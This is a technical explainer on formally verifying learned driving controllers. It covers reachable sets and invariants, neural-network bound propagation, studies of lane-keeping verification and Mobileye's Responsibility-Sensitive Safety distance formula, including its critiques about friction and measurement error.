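# Verifying learned driving controllers: lane keeping, collision avoidance and changing conditions

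## Driving controllers, closed loops and what a proof says

An automated car's controller is software that turns sensor readings into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. In current designs, neural networks do some or all of this work. A neural network is a long formula with thousands to billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Since no one writes down the network's rules, engineers can't check it by reading them. Formal verification of learned driving controllers is the attempt to prove that a car under such a controller stays out of certain bad situations, mainly leaving the lane and hitting something. The proof is a calculation that uses the network's weights and equations for the car's motion.

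### The driving loop

At any moment the car has a state s: its position, heading and speed, and its distance from whatever is around it. A sensor h turns the state into an observation, usually a camera image, and the image also depends on light and weather, c. The controller u turns the image into a command. The car then moves according to its equations of motion f, under the command and under influences w that the controller does not choose, such as wind, tyre grip and the behaviour of other road users. The result is the next state, s′:

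s′ = f(s, u(h(s, c)), w)

The cycle then starts again from s′. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes where the car is, and so changes the next image. If the car steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from further left, and the controller has to compute its next command from an image that its own error produced.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) models such a loop for a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. The state consists of distance and speed. The camera image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller acts 20 times a second, so in each step the distance shrinks by the speed times 0.05 seconds and the speed falls by the deceleration times 0.05 seconds. These updates are basic physics, but there is no formula for h, which gives the image a camera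 records on a given street in given light. Researchers therefore usually replace the camera in the proof with a small generative model called a perception surrogate.

Driving controllers differ in their internal structure. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older modular pipeline, in which one module detects and locates objects, another predicts how they will move, a third plans a path and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end controller replaces these modules with one network, trained as a whole, that maps sensor data directly to driving commands or a trajectory. Tesla made that switch in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Many designs fall between the two. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) calls the more structured kind "modular end-to-end",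 and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained system that still produces explicit lists of objects and road elements as intermediate outputs.

Waymo (2026) has since argued that a pure end-to-end network risks failures nobody can trace. Waymo competes with firms that rely on such networks, so it is not a neutral source, but its argument is relevant to proof. Both kinds of controller run in the same closed loop, but in a modular controller an engineer can state a requirement at the interface between perception and planning, for example that the estimated distance to the car ahead is never wrong by more than a metre. A pure end-to-end network has no such interface, so any requirement has to concern its commands.

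### Testing and proof

Testing runs a system on chosen cases and reports what happened. Formal verification computes a statement that holds for every case in a mathematically described set, including cases nobody has run. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, illustrate the difference with fog, whose density varies continuously and so has infinitely many values, while a test campaign tries only a finite number of them.

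Even a large amount of driving provides limited evidence of safety. Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres to show, at the usual 5% significance level, an improvement on a road type with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Waymo's total is about a twentieth of that. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, point out that repeated trips on quiet highways soon stop adding information. They also leave open how much testing a developer has to repeat after each software update, which is a problem for controllers that keep learning.

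Zhao and colleagues, however, rate formal methods below both simulation and road tests on realism, because a model simple enough to prove things about leaves a lot out. A road test uses the actual car and road, while a proof is about equations that someone wrote to describe them. If those equations leave out black ice, the proof doesn't cover it.

### The safety claim

Written out in full, the claim that a proof tries to establish is this: for every start state in a set I, for every light and weather condition in a set C and every permitted disturbance in a set W, at every step, no state that the car reaches within T steps lies in the unsafe set A. In symbols:

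∀ s₀ ∈ I, ∀ c₀, c₁, … ∈ C, ∀ w₀, w₁, … ∈ W, ∀ t ≤ T: sₜ ∉ A

Each "for every" ranges over a set that somebody chose. In the braking problem of Akinwande and colleagues, I covers distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second. In their colour-camera version, C covers the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. W contains only zero, and the obstacle never moves. A is a distance of zero or less. A proof over these sets establishes a result about braking, but it does not cover rain, a slippery road or a child who runs out from the pavement.

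The choice of sets determines how hard the claim is to satisfy. If I contains only stationary cars with a kilometre of free road, almost any controller passes, whereas no controller can pass if W allows another car to appear anywhere at any time. Akinwande and colleagues let the lighting change freely from one step to the next, twenty times a second, although sunlight does not vary that way. A proof under that assumption also covers steady light, but a failure may require flickering light, in which case it is little evidence of how the controller behaves on an ordinary afternoon.

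A car that never moves would satisfy the claim, so specifications often add a goal the car must reach. In the braking problem, the car must come to a stop.

Industry and regulators call the conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work, such as roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain (ODD). The draft UN technical regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. An ODD is written largely in words, but a proof uses sets defined by numbers. "Daylight, dry road, up to 60 km/h" has to become ranges of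 sun angle, friction and speed, and somebody has to argue that these ranges cover the conditions described, because the proof assumes they do.

### Reachable sets, invariants and time

The direct way to check the claim is to follow the whole set of possible states forward. Let R₀ = I, and let Rₜ₊₁ be the set of all states that one step of the loop can produce from some state in Rₜ, under some condition in C and some disturbance in W. The car is safe for T steps exactly when none of the reachable sets R₀, …, R_T overlaps A.

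Computing reachable sets exactly is infeasible for most networks. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes over-approximation, which computes larger sets that are certain to contain the true ones. If the larger set doesn't overlap A, the set of unsafe states, then neither does the true set. If it does overlap A, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may lie in the part that the method added. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe, but it sometimes returns "undecided" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Simulation errs in the opposite direction, because the states reached in a thousand simulated drives may be only part of the true set.

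Soundness is relative to the model and, in practice, to the computer's arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and Akinwande and colleagues state that they do not claim soundness against rounding errors in the software that computes their bounds. Few people would worry much about that in a research result, but a certificate for a car on sale would need to address it.

A small example shows how the pieces fit. Let e be the car's sideways distance from the middle of the lane, in metres. Suppose the controller removes a fifth of the offset at each step while wind and road pushes add up to 0.1 metres either way:

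e′ = 0.8e + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

The car starts within 0.3 metres of the middle and touches the lane line at 0.7. Its offset can be at most 0.34 metres after one step, 0.372 after two and just under 0.4 after three. The sets of possible offsets keep growing, but more and more slowly, and they never pass 0.5, because from an offset of 0.5 the worst next offset is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is therefore an invariant, a set that the car never leaves once inside. It contains the start set and stays clear of the line, so this one calculation proves that the car never touches the line, after any number of steps.

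Now suppose the method computes each set 10% too wide. The error carries over into the next step and grows. By the ninth step the computed set crosses the lane line at 0.7 metres, although the real car never gets beyond 0.5, so the method returns "undecided" for a safe controller.

This happens with real methods too, and the effect is much larger. Everett compares several on a standard exercise in which a small network pushes a mass along a line. A method that bounded the network's output first and the motion afterwards produced a region more than 650,000 times the area that sampled runs filled. It allowed the strongest push in both directions from every state, although the network pushes one way or the other depending on where the mass is. A method that kept the connection between position and push reduced the ratio to about 1,600, and splitting the start set into 16 pieces reduced it to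 34.

The choice of T matters for the same reason. Akinwande and colleagues follow a braking car for 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, and can close a case as soon as the computed speed has certainly reached zero. Lane keeping has no natural end point, and an hour on the motorway at 20 steps a second is 72,000 steps. Over-approximation is rarely tight enough to prove anything over that many steps. One must either find an invariant, which requires the one-step condition to hold for every image the camera could record anywhere in the set, or accept a guarantee that lasts some seconds.

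### Bounding a network by hand

All of this requires bounds on what the network can output over a whole set of inputs. The standard tool is bound propagation, which passes the set through the network layer by layer. Most of these networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Take a toy network with one input and two such units. The input x is the strength of fog, from 0 for clear air to 1 for dense fog, and the output y is the number of degrees by which the fog shifts the steering:

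a₁ = ReLU(x)  
a₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)  
y = a₁ − 2a₂

In this example, the car can tolerate a shift of up to 0.6 degrees. For a real car, the limit follows from the lane's width and the car's speed. Two tests, one in clear air and one in dense fog, both show no shift (y = 0). The shift is largest halfway between them, at x = 0.5, where it reaches 0.5 degrees. This is within the limit, and the task is to prove that the shift never exceeds it.

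The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. With x between 0 and 1, a₁ lies between 0 and 1. The input to the second unit lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so a₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The output is then at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1. The method cannot certify the network, because the upper limit of 1 exceeds 0.6. This limit is too high because the method ignores that both units depend on the same x. It combines a₁ = 1, which occurs only in dense fog, with a₂ = 0, which occurs only when the fog is at most half strength.

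Splitting the input range into pieces fixes this. With an even number n of equal pieces, the upper limit for this network is 0.5 + 1/n. Four pieces give 0.75 and eight give 0.625, both still too high. Sixteen give 0.5625, which is low enough. The lower limits also hold, and the sixteen pieces cover every value of x, so the proof is complete. Ghalan and colleagues also happen to use sixteen pieces for each camera position in their study of simulated steering.

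A better method keeps track of x. It encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines instead of two constants, which is the idea behind CROWN, the algorithm that Ghalan and colleagues apply. On this range a₁ is exactly x. The second unit always lies above the line 0.5(x − 0.5) and below the line 0.5x. Substituting gives

y ≤ x − 2 × 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.5  
y ≥ x − 2 × 0.5x = 0

and the exact range comes out in one pass, with no cutting at all. The slope of the lower line was a lucky pick. The constant 0 is also a valid lower line, and with it the upper limit goes back to 1. Akinwande and colleagues accordingly have their software tune these slopes. In the networks of Ghalan and colleagues, which have between about 5,000 and 102,000 ReLU units, no choice of lines is likely to fit everywhere, and the slack adds up from layer to layer.

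### Single images and whole drives

Much of the work on verifying image networks proves local robustness, which is narrower than the safety claim. A network is locally robust at an image if changing each pixel by at most δ changes the output by less than ε. This doesn't guarantee that the original output is correct. For example, a network that always commands "straight ahead" is perfectly robust, but it would drive the car off the road at a bend.

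Even a good controller that makes only small errors on each image can fail over many images. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated this on a simulated aircraft that has to stay on a taxiway, a task very close to lane keeping. The network read one camera image per second while the aircraft rolled at 5 metres per second. In 400 undisturbed runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off the centreline at the 20-second mark. They then let a search algorithm alter the images, changing each pixel by at most 3.5% of the brightness range. Pushing the steering the same way at every step did not get the aircraft off the taxiway, but a sequence that pushed it right first and then hard left did, after 21 steps. Random noise of the same size, even with the best of 5,000 samples chosen at each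 step, never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centre, half the distance to the edge. With a limit of 2.7%, the search found no failure, but this doesn't prove that none exists, since a search can miss one.

Judging a network on individual images can also be too strict. Ghalan and colleagues first judged their steering networks by the single worst frame, but some of the networks they rejected drove without trouble, because a brief error that soon reverses hardly moves a car. Determining whether a result about images is too weak or too strict for judging driving requires an analysis that carries each error into the next state.

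### From lane lines to collisions

For lane keeping, the unsafe set A depends only on the car's own position, because the lane lines don't move and the lane's width is known. For collision avoidance, A is contact with another car or a pedestrian, and nearly every term in the equation changes. The state s has to include the positions and speeds of other road users. The set W has to specify what they might do next, and it must rule some actions out, or no controller can pass verification. The sensor h has to detect them, and the controller has to recognize them, even at dusk or as they emerge from behind a parked van. The mathematics of reachable sets and invariants carries over without difficulty. The open questions are which assumptions about other people, and about the car's ability to see them, a collision-avoidance proof needs to guarantee as much as a lane-keeping proof, and whether those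 assumptions hold on a real road.

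## Lane keeping: staying inside fixed boundaries

Of the two tasks, lane keeping is much the easier to turn into mathematics. A car keeps its lane if no part of it crosses either edge. Engineers measure this by the cross-track error e, the sideways distance between the vehicle's centre and the lane's centre. A car in the middle of its lane has half the difference between the two widths to spare on each side, so the requirement is

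|eₜ| ≤ (lane width − car width) / 2, at every step t

In the simulated steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, the lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors. This leaves 0.668 metres on either side when the car is centred.

### How much steering error a lane can absorb

A steering network outputs an angle, so a verifier has to know how many degrees of error correspond to 0.668 metres. Ghalan and colleagues derive this from the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. A car with speed v, wheelbase L (the distance between the axles) and steering angle δ changes its heading ψ at the rate

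dψ/dt = (v/L) tan δ ≈ (v/L) δ

where the approximation holds for small angles, in radians. If the steering is off by a constant Δδ, the heading is off by (v/L) Δδ t after t seconds. A car whose heading is off by Δψ drifts sideways at a speed of about v Δψ. Adding up this drift over T seconds gives the sideways offset

y = v² T² Δδ / (2L)

The simulated car drives at 8.94 m/s (20 mph), its wheelbase is 3.005 metres, and T is 1.85 seconds. Setting y to 0.668 metres and solving for the steering error gives

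Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians

or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, and in those units the tolerance is 0.0120. Ghalan and colleagues use this figure to judge how far fog, darkness or low sun may shift the steering.

The steering tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. With the same T, it is 0.075 degrees at 30 m/s, an ordinary motorway speed. That is about 0.0011 of full steering and less than a tenth of the tolerance at 20 mph. One of the two roads in the study has the geometry of a highway, but the car drives both at 20 mph. Passing on the highway road therefore does not show that a network could hold the lane at real highway speeds.

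T, the least certain number in the formula, is how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on the highway, from the steering bias at which cars began to leave their lane, and used the same value on the second road, an urban arterial. Every highway verdict stays the same when T varies by a factor of 1.7, which changes the tolerance by a factor of almost three, so those networks evidently passed or failed by wide margins. Still, nobody has proved that the fitted value is correct. A reachable-set calculation would not need T, because it would follow the controller's response to each displaced image step by step.

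The lane budget is also generous because it assumes the car is parallel to the lane. After 1.85 seconds of the largest tolerated error, the car points 4.6 degrees away from the lane's direction. The front corner of a 4.7-metre car then reaches about 19 centimetres further sideways than the formula allows for, which is more than a quarter of the budget.

### Why the property suits proof

Because the lane lines don't move, a verifier can define the unsafe set once and use it at every step. The exception is roadworks where temporary lines overrule the painted ones. A proof about the painted lines is still valid there, but it doesn't show that the car stays within the temporary lane.

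Lane keeping can be described with two or three state variables: the car's offset from the centre, its heading and, where the road isn't straight, its position along the road. With so few variables, the set of states is small enough to cover completely. One study described below divides offset and heading into 160 cells and treats each cell separately. Adding the car's own speed and the distance and speed of one car ahead, at ten values each, would increase the number of cells to 160,000.

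The bicycle model's few variables are enough only while the tyres roll exactly where they point, an assumption that can fail on a sharp bend. The tightest bends on the arterial have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, and at 20 mph the sharpest of them requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R = 3.6 m/s². Dry asphalt easily provides enough grip for this, but ice does not. Once the tyres slide, the car's path also depends on its sideways speed, its rate of rotation and the friction under each wheel, so a proof that leaves these out no longer applies to the car.

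Small errors also matter less in lane keeping because the controller can correct them a moment later. The simulated car receives a new steering command every 0.2 seconds. If a single command is off by the full 0.84 degrees and the resulting heading is not corrected, the car drifts about 14 centimetres in 1.85 seconds, compared with 67 centimetres if the error persists. In practice, the next images show the car at a slight angle, and the controller steers back. Ghalan and colleagues therefore compare the tolerance with the average steering shift along the whole road. Worn markings are harder to handle because a network that mistakes a tar seam for the lane line will probably do so again in the following images, and repeated errors with the same sign use up the budget.

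Finally, the equations don't include other road users. The disturbances they model are wind, bumps and slopes, which physics limits, but physics doesn't prevent another driver from changing lanes. A controller can also satisfy the lane-keeping property while driving into a car parked in its lane. The property forbids steering around the car, since that would mean crossing the line.

### A lane keeper built on LaneNet

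Even when all these premises hold, the car's camera-based perception can still be wrong. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues examined how large the perception errors can be before the car stops returning to the centre of the lane.

The vehicle is a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car. It drives at a constant speed v of 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h, and steers ten times a second, according to the earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021). The only learned part is LaneNet, a published neural network that marks which pixels of a 512 by 256 image belong to lane lines. Ordinary code fits curves to those pixels, projects them onto a view from above and computes the car's offset d from the lane's centre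 and the angle ψ between car and lane. A short formula called the Stanley controller turns these into a steering angle, ψ + arctan(0.45 d / v), up to a limit of 35 degrees.

Hsieh and colleagues see no sense in proving anything about the camera, since nobody knows exactly how light or road surface changes an image. They replace the camera and LaneNet together with a simple rule, which they call an approximate abstraction of perception. For each true pair z* = (d*, ψ*), the rule allows any estimate z in a disc:

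M(z*) = { z : ‖z − (A z* + b)‖ ≤ r }

To find the disc's centre, they divide the states with offsets up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees into cells, run LaneNet on simulated images from each cell and fit A and b by linear regression. If LaneNet usually places the car too far left in a cell, the centre also moves left.

The safety requirement, not the data, determines the radius r. In each cell, an optimisation program searches for the estimate nearest the disc's centre that would make the combined error √(d² + ψ²) increase over the step, with d in metres and ψ in radians. The radius is slightly less than the distance from the disc's centre to that estimate. A large disc is harmless when the car is one metre off the lane's centre and parallel to the lane, because the car recovers whether its estimated offset is 0.8 or 1.3 metres.

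With the discs in place of LaneNet, the combined error can't grow from one step to the next. A car that starts in the permitted range has an error of at most √(1.2² + 0.26²) ≈ 1.23, so the middle of its front axle stays within 1.23 metres of the lane's centre as long as its heading stays within the range that the cells cover. The unsafe set begins at 2.0 metres. This limit is looser than the definition above, because the lane is 4 metres wide and a car whose front axle is centred on the lane's edge is already half outside. The 1.23-metre bound would still satisfy the stricter definition for a car that is parallel to the lane and up to about 1.5 metres wide. Hsieh and colleagues also checked the controller's C code with CBMC, a program that searches for violations of stated conditions, because the code can differ from the formula. For instance, the code computes the arctangent in a way that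 avoids dividing by zero.

All of this is conditional on LaneNet's estimates falling inside the discs, and that part is a measurement. For every cell, Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 simulated images, from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They counted the share p̂ of estimates inside the disc, which they call the precision. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits how much lower the true share p can be. With N images and confidence 1 − α,

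p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln α / (2N))

which for 300 images and 90% confidence means at most 0.062 lower.

The measured share exceeded 90% in some cells. Using finer cells raised the share, as did testing only on two-lane roads. Around the centre of the lane, it was close to zero. A perfectly centred and aligned car has no error, so almost any mistake in the estimate makes the error grow, and the disc shrinks to nothing. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this matters little because these are the safest states. But a good lane keeper spends nearly all its time in these states, so a guarantee for a whole drive has to cover them.

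The trouble comes from the requirement more than from LaneNet. In the one-line lane keeper of the previous section, a gust can push a centred car out to 0.1 metres, so the error grows even though the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is an invariant. A requirement that let the error grow near the centre but not further out would probably work here too, since at 2.8 m/s the car covers only 28 centimetres per step. The 2021 version supports this explanation. Its experiments measured the error differently, and the cells with low precision moved, as we would expect if the requirement were the main cause.

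A precision of 90% is weaker than it sounds. At ten images a second, if each estimate independently had a 90% chance of falling inside its disc, all ten would do so in only 35% of seconds. The controller could do better than this suggests, because the radius allows for the worst state in a cell and an estimate outside the disc is often harmless. It could also do worse, because mistakes on similar images tend to repeat. The 90% confidence applies to each cell separately, so up to 16 of the 160 cells could be expected to miss their bound. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as a probability of safety, because they drew their test images evenly from the simulator and real driving has a different distribution.

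### Road following with a computable camera

The statistical gap disappears if the camera's images can be computed exactly from the scene. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use a virtual scene made of coloured triangles, in which the rules of computer graphics determine every pixel. They model a road-following quadcopter. Every 33 milliseconds, a small neural network takes a 49-by-49-pixel image and chooses left, straight or right. The quadcopter must reach a plane about 9.5 metres ahead without touching the tree-like obstacles beside or on the road. This isn't lane keeping, but the obstacles are fixed, as lane boundaries are.

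The method relies on the limited resolution of digital images. If the camera moves a little, a triangle's corner usually stays in the same pixel. With this camera, one pixel covers about 15 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres. The image stays identical as long as every visible corner, and every point where an edge leaves the picture, remains in its pixel. Habeeb and colleagues call a set of camera positions that meets this condition an image-invariant region. The network gives the same command everywhere in the region, so running it once gives the command for infinitely many positions.

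The algorithm splits the start region into image-invariant regions and runs the network on one image from each. It then shifts each region by the resulting command and checks whether the volume swept out touches a triangle. It splits the shifted regions again and repeats these steps until every region has passed the target plane or one has collided. The result is exact: the algorithm reports "unsafe" if and only if a collision exists in the model. It uses only the network's outputs, so it avoids the loose bounds that accumulate from layer to layer in bound propagation.

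The running time depends on the number of regions, which grows because each additional corner in the scene divides space more finely. With a one-centimetre cube as the start region, the basic algorithm proved a scene with 36 edges safe in 54 seconds but reached its 30-minute limit on a scene with 66. A second version, which merges regions that lead to the same command and then checks whether any collision it finds is genuine, proved the 66-edge scene safe in four minutes. The slowest of its other safety proofs took about 40 minutes. For the largest scene, with 786 edges, Habeeb and colleagues had to reduce the start region to a quarter of a cubic centimetre before they could prove the scene safe.

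*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, a follow-up by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, replaces single images with interval images, which store the lowest and highest colour values for each pixel, and bounds the network's response to them with a tool from the CROWN family. It also adds a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor. The method handled a model of a London street with 95,850 edges, though analysing one such scene for a path of 10.5 metres took about 82 hours. For targets 25.5 metres away, five scenes remained undecided after 20 hours. The outcome can also depend heavily on the size of the start set. In a scene with 39 edges, every path from a one-centimetre cube of starting positions was safe, but a three-centimetre cube at the same place contained a start that led to a collision.

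These proofs concern the actual network rather than a fitted substitute, which Habeeb and colleagues claim as an advantage over approximate abstractions such as the discs. But the proofs require a complete 3D model of the world with fixed colours, so a change of light would require a new proof. The vehicle is modelled as a point whose camera always faces the same way, even when it moves left or right. That may be an acceptable simplification for a quadcopter, but a car can only move sideways by turning, and in the steering calculation above, the growing heading error carries the car out of its lane. Habeeb and colleagues describe how to add orientation, but their experiments don't include it.

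Newer work models perception in ways that fall between a fitted disc and a complete scene. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a mapping from states to images that verification tools can bound, and uses geometric changes to the image to represent uncertainty about what the camera records. *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following* (Ma, 2024) uses a perception surrogate for lane following in the CARLA simulator and trains the controllers with verification in mind. The proof covers only the surrogate's images, so someone still has to show that they resemble the camera's.

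### Speed, obstacles and the decision to stay in the lane

Even if such a proof were completed for a real car, it would still take the speed as given. In the study by Ghalan and colleagues, a conventional controller holds the car at 20 mph and the network only steers. The highway's tightest bends have a radius of 45 to 63 metres. At 30 m/s, the sharpest would require a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can supply on dry asphalt, so no steering command could keep the car in its lane. Slowing down in time is a separate task, and braking in the bend uses some of the grip needed for steering.

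The lane-keeping condition includes no obstacles, while the property that Habeeb and colleagues prove includes only stationary ones in a scene whose geometry is completely known.

The proof also assumes that the car should stay in its lane. At an intersection, the lines often stop, and the car has to choose a path before it can follow one. Ghalan and colleagues used a conventional path-following controller at the arterial's two intersections and excluded the results from every measurement. Elsewhere, a driver may have to cross a line to let an ambulance through or to pass a parked van. One could weaken the requirement to "stay in the lane unless the way ahead is blocked and the next lane is free", but the verifier would then need the positions and speeds of the vehicles in the next lane.

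## Keeping a safe distance from other vehicles

The simplest collision problem has two cars in one lane, with the learned controller driving the one behind. Let d be the gap between the follower's front bumper and the leader's rear bumper. The cars collide when d reaches zero, so the unsafe set is as easy to write down as the one for lane keeping. But the stretch of road that the follower must stay off moves with the leader's rear bumper, whose position in three seconds depends on what the leader's driver does in the meantime.

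A following car can be too close to avoid a collision by braking, even while there is still a gap between it and the car ahead. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 56 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s², so it will hit a stationary car 20 metres ahead. The verifier therefore has to find an invariant set of states from which the follower can still avoid a collision. The size of that set depends on how hard the leader might brake, which the follower can't measure in advance.

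### The safe distance formula

The best-known answer comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For two cars in a lane, RSS fixes a worst case. The leader suddenly brakes at its maximum rate. The follower takes some time to react and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, at a rate it can count on, until it stands still. The gap that just suffices is

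d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b is the follower's assured braking and B is the hardest braking the follower expects of the leader. The first two terms are the distance that the follower covers while reacting. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached. The last term is the leader's stopping distance, which the follower may subtract because the leader moves forward by that much before it stops.

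Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s when the leader brakes at B = 8 m/s². The follower takes 0.5 seconds to react, accelerating at a = 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at b = 5 m/s². While reacting, it covers 15 metres, plus 0.4 metres because it accelerates, and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then needs another 99.2 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 56.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore 15 + 0.4 + 99.2 − 56.3, or about 58 metres, close to the 60 metres given by the two-second rule.

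If the follower can count on only 3 m/s² of braking, its stopping distance grows to 165.4 metres and the safe distance to about 125 metres, with no change in its speed, its reaction time or the leader's motion. A wet road or worn tyres could reduce braking this much.

The leader's braking B has a similar effect, but it is a property of someone else's car. If the follower has to allow for a leader that stops instantly, the last term disappears and the safe distance in the first example doubles to 115 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a large B covers more real cars but makes the follower keep so far back that traffic can't flow. They want regulators to set the parameters, since these amount to rules about what one driver may assume of another.

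If the leader brakes harder than the follower (B > b), the gap shrinks from the moment their speeds are equal until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so comparing the stopping points is enough to show that the formula works.

To cover a whole drive, RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the gap is below d_min and prescribes a response. For up to ρ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b for as long as the danger lasts, and if it stops, it must not move off until the danger is over. A collision can only happen after the situation has become dangerous, and the response then prevents it. The same reasoning applies each time a dangerous situation arises, so the guarantee has no time limit. An invariant achieves the same in the lane-keeping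 example, but here the set of permitted states depends on two cars.

### Never colliding and never causing a collision

RSS aims for a car that never causes a collision, but it does not guarantee that the car will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a busy highway with vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into the car, no command could have prevented the crash, and the car can rule out such situations only by staying off the road. They base their standard on the duty of care in tort law, which is the obligation to use reasonable care when one's actions could harm others.

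The two promises differ in the set W of permitted disturbances. For "never collides", W must contain everything other drivers might physically do, while for "never causes a collision" it need only contain what they might reasonably do, which RSS must define. In a single lane, RSS assumes that the leader does not brake harder than B or reverse into the follower, and the proof no longer applies if the leader does either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that there would be no collisions if all road users kept to the rules and the assumptions behind them. They also extend the rules to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and places with limited visibility.

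When another car cuts in, the follower can obey every RSS rule and still crash. Suppose the follower keeps its 58 metres and another car moves into the gap, 15 metres ahead. The follower is now in a dangerous situation that it did not create. RSS requires it to brake, but if the other car brakes hard at once, the follower may hit it anyway. A longer safe distance makes such cut-ins more tempting, so cautious parameters could lead to more situations that the single-lane proof doesn't cover.

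A Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) proof rules out every collision that the car's own driving would have caused. This guarantee is weaker than ruling out all collisions, but it is still useful. It depends on how blame is assigned as well as on physics. Accident statistics count every crash the car is in, so nobody can check an RSS proof against them without first deciding who was at fault in each crash.

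### Friction, slopes and measurements

The formula also needs correct numbers for the follower's own car. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens to RSS when these numbers vary. Intel employed Weast, paid for the research and was using RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye, so the objections do not come from a rival.

Koopman and colleagues found a case that the formula itself gets wrong. If the follower can brake harder than the leader, the two cars can collide while both are still moving, even though the follower's stopping point is behind the leader's. If the braking rates in the example above are swapped, so that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 5 m/s², the formula gives a negative distance, which means that no gap is necessary. But the follower closes 1 metre during its reaction time and another 2.7 metres before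 its speed drops to the leader's, so it needs a gap of 3.7 metres. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the leader brakes harder (B > b), a restriction missing from the stated result. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula, which adds only a few metres to the required distance.

The physical objections are harder to answer. On a flat road a car can't brake harder than μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s², so an assured braking rate b of 5 m/s² requires a μ of at least 0.51. On a downhill slope with angle θ, the limit falls to g(μ cos θ − sin θ). With the same μ, a 10% downhill gradient reduces b from 5 to 4 m/s². If the leader has already reached level ground, the safe distance in the example then rises from 58 to 83 metres. Bends, hot brakes, wet brake discs and worn treads can each lower b further.

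Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s under different braking rates. It is 40.5 metres if the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more and the leader brakes at no more than 1 g. If the follower is on ice and can count on only 0.05 g, the distance is 695 metres. It rises to 727 metres if the leader's braking also has no assumed limit. These conditions can occur on the same road on the same day, or even at the same moment, if the leader brakes on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. A car that always kept the distance needed on ice would leave too large a gap to be useful in summer.

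Measurement error adds a further difficulty. In the example, if the leader's speed is measured as 30 m/s when it is really 29 m/s, the calculated safe distance is 3.7 metres too short. An engineer can add a margin for an error of known size, but Koopman and colleagues point out that sensor noise has no strict upper limit and that a run of bad readings is always possible. If the designer picks a "worst case" that holds only most of the time, the proof holds only with some unstated probability.

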